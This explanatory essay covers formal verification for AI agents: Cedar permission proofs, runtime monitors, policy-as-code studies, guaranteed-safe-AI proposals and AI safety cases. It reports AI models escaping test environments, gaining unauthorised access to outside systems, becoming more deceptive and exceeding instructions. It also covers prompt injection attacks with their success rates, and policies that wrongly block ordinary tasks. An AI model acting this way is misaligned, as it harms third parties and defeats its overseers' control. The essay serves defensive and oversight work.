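Some limits are easy to enforce on an AI agent. A monitor could add each requested payment to the day's total and refuse any that would take the total above $1,000. Proving that the agent can never exceed this limit would be straightforward. But the monitor must check each payment in advance, because the agent may be unable to get the money back. It therefore acts as a permission check, with no fallback for recovering from a bad payment.

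The spending limit would still let the agent send $900 to a fraudster. A monitor would have to judge whether an invoice is genuine to catch that, and work out what an email implies to catch a misleading one. Only another large model could do this reasonably well, and nobody can verify that model either. Such a monitor may still be useful, but the evidence that it works would come from tests instead of proof.

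Stopping an agent can also do damage. Stopping it halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, for example, may leave some records in the old database and some in the new one. The designers would need to divide the job into steps that the agent can either finish or undo.

Runtime monitors therefore suit agents where the danger can be counted and the monitor can block an action before it happens. They protect much less well against harm that depends on what a message means.

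### What nuclear and aviation regulators say

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI, but few specific rules. In 2023 the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). In September 2024 the NRC published a joint paper with the British and Canadian regulators. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls this the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector.

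Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the 27-page paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) discusses how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of AI failure. It also covers human factors and how to add AI to existing plant systems. The WINS (2024) briefing lists existing safety and security engineering principles among the paper's main topics. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, so it has no legal force.

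*Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, from World Nuclear News, quotes the three regulators as seeing a possible benefit in AI that could be "dynamically retrained". Engineers would have to repeat any proof about the network after each retraining, but could keep the proofs about a monitor if the plant's limits stayed the same.

The 2026 common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also covers machine learning, so a neural network in a protection system would face the same demands as other safety software.

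European aviation regulators are closer to binding rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

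In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which its developer says it will work. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over which version is in use. A proof about a network could contribute to this evidence if engineers can describe part of the domain as a region of inputs. Collins Aerospace, which supplies aircraft manufacturers, provided the competition's networks for predicting the remaining life of parts because it regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing certification authorities that a network has no unintended functions.

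## Proofs about the permissions and isolation around an AI model

A language model only produces text. When an AI agent deletes a file or makes a payment, a conventional program reads the model's output and carries out the action. Other conventional software controls what the agent has permission to do, which networks its computer can reach, when a person must approve a step, and what goes into the logs. Engineers can verify much of this software, even though they can prove very little about the model.

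Permission checks suit formal methods for much the same reasons as reactor trip logic. An access rule depends on a few discrete facts, such as the requester, the action and the file. Engineers can state the rule exactly, and the program that applies it can be small. As with a runtime monitor, retraining the model does not invalidate a proof about that program.

### How Cedar makes a decision

Amazon's policy language Cedar is a good example because its designers have published both their proofs and their bugs. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how an application sends Cedar a request with three main parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, and the resource (what the action affects). Each policy either permits or forbids some set of requests. If p₁ to pₘ are the conditions of the permit policies, and f₁ to fₙ those of the forbid policies, the rule is:

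allow if and only if (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ)

A request that matches no policy is therefore refused, much as a reactor channel that loses power votes for a trip. The designers left general loops and side effects out of the language, so every decision finishes and the order of the policies doesn't affect the result.

### What the designers proved and what they tested

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team wrote Cedar twice. One version is a readable model of 1,673 lines in the theorem prover Lean. The other is the program that customers run, which has 15,693 lines of Rust. Another 5,714 lines of Lean prove seven properties of the model:

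- A matching forbid policy always leads to a refusal.
- A request that matches no permit policy is refused.
- Every allowed request matches some permit policy.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, do not affect the decision.
- The method for skipping irrelevant policies never changes the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
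- Every function finishes.

The property about the validator matters because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If the ignored policy was meant to forbid a request, Cedar may allow that request. The validator catches most of these errors in advance, as long as the application's data have the structure the developer declared.

All seven proofs are about the Lean model. The team considered running code generated from the model but expected that code to be hard to debug, and they found the tools for verifying Rust code too limited. Instead, they test whether the Lean model and the Rust program agree. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies, requests and data sets, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference. Csmith tests C compilers in a similar way. The team also tests some parts of the Rust program that have no Lean model, such as the policy parser.

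| Method | Bugs found | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing the Rust program with the model | 10 | 6 in making decisions, 4 in the validator |
| Random tests of the Rust program alone | 11 | 6 in the parser, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |

Some of the differences were mistakes in the model, such as rejecting "::", which is a valid internet address. One of the bugs found by proof could make the validator run forever. Random tests would probably never have found it, because very few inputs trigger it.

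Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the Rust program mishandled the operator `in`, which many access rules depend on to check, for instance, whether a file is inside a folder. No proof about the model could have revealed this bug, because it was only in the Rust code.

### One policy, checked for every request

Suppose a company wants its AI agent to write only to project storage. In Cedar, the policy could be:

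```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"write",
  resource in Folder::"project"
);
```

The property to prove is that for every request *r* and every possible arrangement of files and folders,

allowed(*r*) ∧ principal(*r*) = assistant ∧ action(*r*) = write ⇒ resource(*r*) in project.

Cedar's analysis tool translates the policies into logic and uses a solver to search for a counterexample, which would be a case where the policies let the agent write to a resource outside the project folder. If this is the only policy, no counterexample exists, because Cedar allows the write only if the resource is in that folder. The result holds for any number of files.

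Now suppose that a colleague adds a policy that lets everyone do anything with files they own:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The policy looks harmless, but the solver finds a counterexample in which the agent owns a file in the payroll folder and asks to write to it. The company can prevent this with a forbid policy:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
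  action == Action::"write",
  resource
) unless { resource in Folder::"project" };
```

Since forbid policies override permit policies, the property now holds whatever permit policies anyone adds later.

A mistake in the translation into logic could make the tool miss a counterexample. Torlak (2026) therefore proves in *SymCert* that the analyses find a counterexample whenever one exists and never report a false one. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation, though the solver must still be trusted. Modelling and proving five analyses took one working day, and three later extensions of the language took four to eight days each. These figures exclude the time spent building the framework, but they suggest that proofs about a small, stable language can take little work to maintain.

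Even if the proof and all its assumptions are correct, the agent could still cause at least three kinds of harm:

- **Damage inside the project.** The agent could replace the only good copy of the project's data with nonsense.
- **Leaks.** The agent could email a confidential file to a stranger, if other policies let it read the file and send the email. The property covers only writes.
- **Damage through another program.** The agent could save a faulty script in project storage. If a program with wider permissions later runs the script, that program could damage files elsewhere.

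More rules would help with some of this. The company could keep old versions of every file, or forbid email to outside addresses. But no access rule can detect whether a new version of a report is nonsense.

The proof also assumes that Cedar has correct information about the folders and that every write goes through Cedar. If an administrator moves the payroll folder into the project folder by mistake, Cedar will allow the agent to write to it.

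### Cedar as a gate for AI agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed Cedar policies for AI agents in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and released them in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway checks each of the agent's requests before it reaches a tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the model as untrusted because the model can make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads (prompt injection).

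In an AWS example, a shop's agent may apply a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model. Cedar can refuse a discount on 49 items, but it cannot check whether the customer really asked for 50 when the model reports that number.

Administrators can describe their rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. The analysis tool then checks for signs of a bad translation, such as a policy that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum and so never permits anything. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. Cedar now allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition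 items, which it used to refuse, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, and a person has to decide whether that was intended.

In June 2026, AWS extended the system with content filters that look for prompt injection and sensitive data. The filters classify text by its meaning, which access rules cannot do. In August, AWS began to let customers use Cedar to keep each user's stored agent memory separate.

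### Writing rules that agents can work under

Block rates alone do not show whether a policy is good, because a policy that refuses every request is safe but useless. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Earlier researchers had written checks for only 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents at work through the new policies.

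The policies blocked 94–100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record, including runs on the benchmark's ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to misuse the agent. Many of the refusals came from rules that required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before each change. The agents could not respond to these refusals because Mondl and colleagues applied the policies to recordings of the runs afterwards. The study therefore shows that the policies have broad coverage, but not whether an agent could work under them. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too often.

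Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often machine-written rules are defective. They found structural faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer-service agent and 13% of those for a shop's agent. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before taking any action, which blocked the two tools that perform authentication. Simple automatic checks caught such faults without a theorem prover. By replaying old conversations, they also found a rule that had no structural fault but blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

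With the repaired rules in place, the share of state-changing actions that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Under a more permissive reading of the policy's confirmation rule, the starting figure would have been 36.8%.

Some rules, such as "look up the booking before cancelling it", also depend on what has already happened. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot check these rules unless the application supplies the history. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker in Lean whose rules can refer to the past, much like the O operator in model checking. They proved that its decisions always match the mathematical meaning of the rules. If a rule requires the customer's approval, that approval applies only to the exact action the customer saw and can be used only once.

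### Blocked attacks, false refusals and finished tasks

The table shows how these systems affected attacks and ordinary work. Progent is an older system that has a language model write a new policy for each user request. Its result comes from Yu and colleagues, who developed a rival system and ran Progent for comparison.

| System and test | Harmful outcomes, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with checks |
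|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, customer service | At least 33 forbidden actions; none | 72.7%; 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, agent allowed only to read | 57.9% of direct attacks succeeded; 5.9% | 53.1%; 12.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% of attacks succeeded; 0% | 79.2%; 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | 46.5% of attacks succeeded; 5.6% | 79.2%; 62.5% |

LeanGuard's worst result for ordinary tasks is mostly due to the policy. The agent had no permission to change anything, so it could not finish any task that required a change. In the telecom tests, where ordinary tasks required only read access, the agent's success rate stayed the same.

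In the banking tests, one NOMOS rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to the attack by sending money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed. The rule was enforced correctly in all these cases, but it only approximated "payments the user wants", just as the A320's landing rule only approximated "the aircraft is on the runway".

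Blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent finds an acceptable way to finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models with a system that blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. After an action was blocked, they recovered at most 21% of the time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that blocking individual actions is not enough for safe completion, and notes that the guarantees from runtime checks extend only one or a few steps ahead.

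Better feedback and planning can help agents continue after a blocked action. Agents recovered 48 blocked actions when LeanGuard told them which rule they had broken, compared with 34 after a bare refusal. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, which a tool verifies before the agent acts. If the system later blocks an action, the agent can return to the verified plan. *SOTERIA* reports no policy violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives tested.

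Checks can even raise task success by stopping a mistake that the agent could not undo. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that four simple handwritten checks on an airline agent raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%.

All these guarantees depend on the checker monitoring every action that matters and receiving true information about it. Sankar and colleagues state both conditions explicitly. Several AI agents reached external systems during tests in 2026, which shows how such conditions can fail.

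### The 2026 incidents as a test of the assumptions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced the incidents to six of them. A misconfiguration, which followed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment, gave the models internet access even though their instructions said they had none.

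A proof about the intended design would have succeeded but prevented nothing, because the real machines were set up differently. Proofs about the Paris line 14 software similarly depended on correct track data, which RATP checked separately. A tool that read the machines' actual network settings could have found the open path to the internet and returned it as a counterexample. Trying to connect would probably have revealed it too. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

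The same post describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. The network rules may have worked as written, in which case verifying them would only have confirmed that the model could reach the internet. The testers would have needed a narrower rule, such as a list of the systems in the exercise.

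An incident at OpenAI is the hardest case for formal methods. In July 2026, the company's models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the environment. But the environment relied on a shared service with flaws nobody knew about.

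If engineers had proved beforehand that the test machines could reach only this service, the proof could have been entirely correct while leaving the service in its trusted base, the part assumed to be secure. Proving the service secure would be a much larger job than proving a permission checker, because the service was general-purpose software from another company. Trying to prove that separate agents could not affect each other might still have been useful, because engineers would have had to explain why a service all the agents used was safe.

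Engineers can also change the design so that less depends on any one component. OpenAI says its new controls should ensure that a single compromised component does not give access to the internet. Nuclear regulators similarly require that no single failure disable protection. A tool could check OpenAI's controls on a map of the network by assuming that an attacker controls each component in turn, much as VTT's analysts assumed that one division of a protection system could fail. This check would not cover a flaw shared by two components.

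| Incident | Assumption that failed | What a proof could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The environment was configured as intended | Exposed the error, if it used the real settings |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model would stay within the exercise when given internet access | Little, without a rule that defined the exercise |
| OpenAI | A trusted shared service had no serious flaws | Shown how much depended on the service; proving the service itself would have been very hard |

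These explanations come mainly from the companies themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Anthropic was still planning an independent review in August. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, but by the end of August it attributed them to both.

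OpenAI also failed to act on warnings. A team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other signs. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the tests. The company says its current monitor, a model that reads other models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

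For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants such shutdowns to be automatic. A program that stops a test when nobody has cleared an alert in time would be as easy to verify as a reactor trip. The alert would still come from a language model, whose accuracy OpenAI can test but not prove.

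## Proposals to prove AI behaviour safe, and the objections

A verified permission check can keep an AI agent inside one folder, but it cannot determine whether the files the agent writes there will do harm. Some researchers want to go further and prove that the effects of an AI system's actions are safe.

### Hardware that refuses unproven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false statement, so people could accept a proof from an AI they distrust, as long as they trust the program that checks it.

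Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would run a program only after verifying its proof. They apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design program would release only designs proven safe for people, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof.

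They expect most of the programs deployed this way to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. AI would discover a useful algorithm, and other tools would turn it into code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what he calls a toy example, in which a neural network learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly.

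### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework that could keep the neural network. They think tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

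"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI decides how fast to charge a large battery that shares a power line with a town. The line can carry 100 megawatts (MW), and the town will use between 60 and 80 MW over the next hour. If *d* is the town's demand and *c* the charging rate, the verifier has to prove that

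*d* + *c* ≤ 100 for every *d* from 60 to 80.

This holds exactly when *c* is at most 20. The verifier therefore approves an AI proposal of 15 MW and refuses one of 25 MW. The proof is about the proposal, so the network that made it can be any size.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version | In the battery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | Flow equals demand plus charging; demand is 60–80 MW |
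| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules covering safety comprehensively | Flow never exceeds 100 MW |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read | The inequality above |

### Defining harm

Nobody has a formula for which chatbot answers are harmful, whereas electrical engineers know what overloads a power line. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could require the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. They could also measure something simpler, such as complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints by making it harder to complain.

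Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on proving AI behaviour safe are fundamental, not just practical. The argument rests partly on a result that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone doesn't rule out useful proofs, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and tools still settle many cases.

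One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole machine. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry (2022), in work on verified AI that Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, point out that this can be possible even when a component has no exact specification. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but engineers can require a car to stay a certain distance from pedestrians. This approach works because distance is measurable, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, whose advice does harm only through what people do with it.

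Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. That is true, but a developer who trains a model towards an approximate goal does not claim a guarantee.

### Modelling people and society

Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system should behave safely with probability at least

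(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in ten thousand and the AI makes one decision a minute, the guarantee is about 87% for a day but only 36% for a week. The choice of ε is also partly a judgement, like the probability that a program is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned models whose error can be measured, which could make the choice less arbitrary. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, explains that mistakes in observation, memory, planning or execution, as well as prediction errors, can cause unsafe decisions.

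Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting one response, as the battery example does with the town's demand. The range must be wide enough to include what people actually do, but a wide range can make the system useless. If demand could be anything up to 100 MW, the only charging rate the verifier could approve would be zero. Grid operators can use their records to set a sensible range, but the range of ways a population might react to a political message would be so wide that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

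They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because people might not be able to read the AI's model, and a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, not just the one that a harmful plan needs.

### Assumptions about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, estimating that the proofs some proposals require would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

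Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. But they think present theories are accurate enough in many situations, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a proof might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. The same answer is a reasonable reply to him, because a new theory of gravity is unlikely to change how much current a power line can carry.

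In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. The second Darlington project supports his argument for software. Another commenter, though a keen supporter of proof-carrying code, called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make "certain pathogens". This is a narrower claim than that it will never make anything dangerous, which would require the biology that Dickson says is missing. Proving that the machine will never make a sequence on a fixed list requires only a comparison of letters, but a new pathogen would not be on the list.

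Proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro propose countering this with hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but a proof about the detector would also depend on assumptions about what attackers can do.

### Networks too large to verify

No current tool can verify a network anywhere near the size of a modern language model, and the proposals mostly avoid having to. The battery's verifier checks each of the AI's proposals rather than the network, and Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with code. Extracting code works for addition, which has a short algorithm, but it is unclear whether a language model's ability to interpret a contract could be written as a program that people could specify and verify.

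Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend replacing a network with a simpler description in the proof, and dividing the proof into obligations for each component. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and its camera network measures the distance to an obstacle to within 5 metres. If the car brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to 45 metres, the true distance is at least 40 metres and the car stops in time. The proof describes the network only by its maximum error. Evidence for the 5-metre limit would probably have to come from tests, and a monitor would need to check for conditions the tests did not cover, such as fog.

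### Safe systems that cannot compete

Companies may prefer a more capable system without a proof. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but thinks verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the conflict is also mathematical. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, no system can be all three. The definitions are very strict, though, and a battery controller can be safe without matching people at everything.

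Tegmark would use legislation to address the competition. He compares AI with medicines, which companies may not sell without evidence of their safety, and wants to ban AGI that has no quantitative safety limits. He and Omohundro would make the ban automatic by requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to block unproven code. This would work only if governments and chipmakers around the world agreed to it.

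### What ARIA kept and dropped

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" like the battery's verifier.

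ARIA has dropped one of the programme's original three parts, which would have trained AI models for this work. ARIA (2025) explains that general AI progress was likely to provide many of the same abilities, and that the programme would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. It moved the £18 million to software tools. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

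The planned toolkit would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs at once. It would include a database that can reject new entries that lack a proof, and tools to help people audit the specifications and assumptions. Ammann's plan presents these as goals and does not report a working gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices.

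Some evidence supports starting with cybersecurity. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA still hopes to move on to power grids and industrial plants, where it could certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. The replies to the objections are strongest for bounded systems like these. ARIA's programme ends in 2027.

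### Safety cases when proof is unavailable

If nobody can specify the required behaviour or model the world well enough for a proof, a developer can still present a safety case, as nuclear operators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable general models explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie such a case to a given context of use. For example, an argument about a model in a sealed test environment does not apply once the model can send email.

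On 28 September 2026, after several of its agents had escaped from test environments, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

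The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation should cover:

- **Training:** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment:** Partly trained versions of the model should try to break out of the test environment, so that engineers can close the gaps they find.
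- **Monitoring:** A live system should look for harmful actions, alert a person and automatically pause the run if necessary.
- **Records:** Logs of the agents' activity should be impossible to alter.

Most of the evidence would come from tests, which is a particular weakness for containment because the model becomes more capable during training. A version from late in the run might find an escape that an earlier one missed. The guidelines also cover only this kind of training, not how companies or customers later use the model.

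In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now trained its frontier models without live internet access. The company relies on several layers of protection in case one fails, but the layers may fail together, as two reactor protection systems can. For example, a model skilled enough to escape its test environment may also be better at hiding its intentions from the monitor.

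In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would put the company "miles ahead" of what it does now.

### How this differs from nuclear licensing

In nuclear power, public regulations set the main requirements, and the plant's designers work out specific limits, which the regulator reviews. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own guidelines for training. It also wants international standards to define what counts as good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It plans to form a standards body with Google and Anthropic, which would mean the companies help write the rules they have to follow.

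In November, OpenAI signed agreements for independent checking with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

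According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI can also ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these arrangements. Nuclear reviewers, by contrast, must examine the final version of the software, and a regulator can withhold the licence until they have.

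A change to an AI model is harder to isolate than a change to reactor software. Darlington's first licence allowed no changes, but reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters throughout training, so a safety case written beforehand cannot describe the finished model. OpenAI therefore requires another safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. These reviews resemble the staged approval of Darlington's first reactor. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that EU rules require OpenAI to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk.

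The clearest difference is who can refuse permission. Canada's regulator could keep Darlington closed, however much the delay cost its owner. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September and cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions, but it can reverse both decisions itself. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of "loss of control", but unlike a licensing decision, the lawsuit came after the event.

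OpenAI wants binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments should have.

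Setting the thresholds is also difficult. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, whereas an inspector can check a reactor's pressure sensor against another gauge.

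### Licensing a technology that changes every month

The main doubt about nuclear-style licensing for AI is whether it could keep up with new models. More than four years passed between the critical audit of Darlington's software in 1985 and the full-power licence. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A developer could therefore replace a model before regulators finish a long review of it. OpenAI's warning about unexpected complexity adds to the doubt, because evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

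One answer is thezvi's argument that the release cycle has become too fast and that companies can skip a version. OpenAI accepts that its safety requirements slow its releases.

A regulator could also license the parts of an AI system that change slowly. If engineers verify an agent's permission checks, a new model can use them without a new proof, and the regulator can spend its time on the model. That would shorten the review, but each model would still need testing. The deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was a fault in the model, and OpenAI found it by testing.
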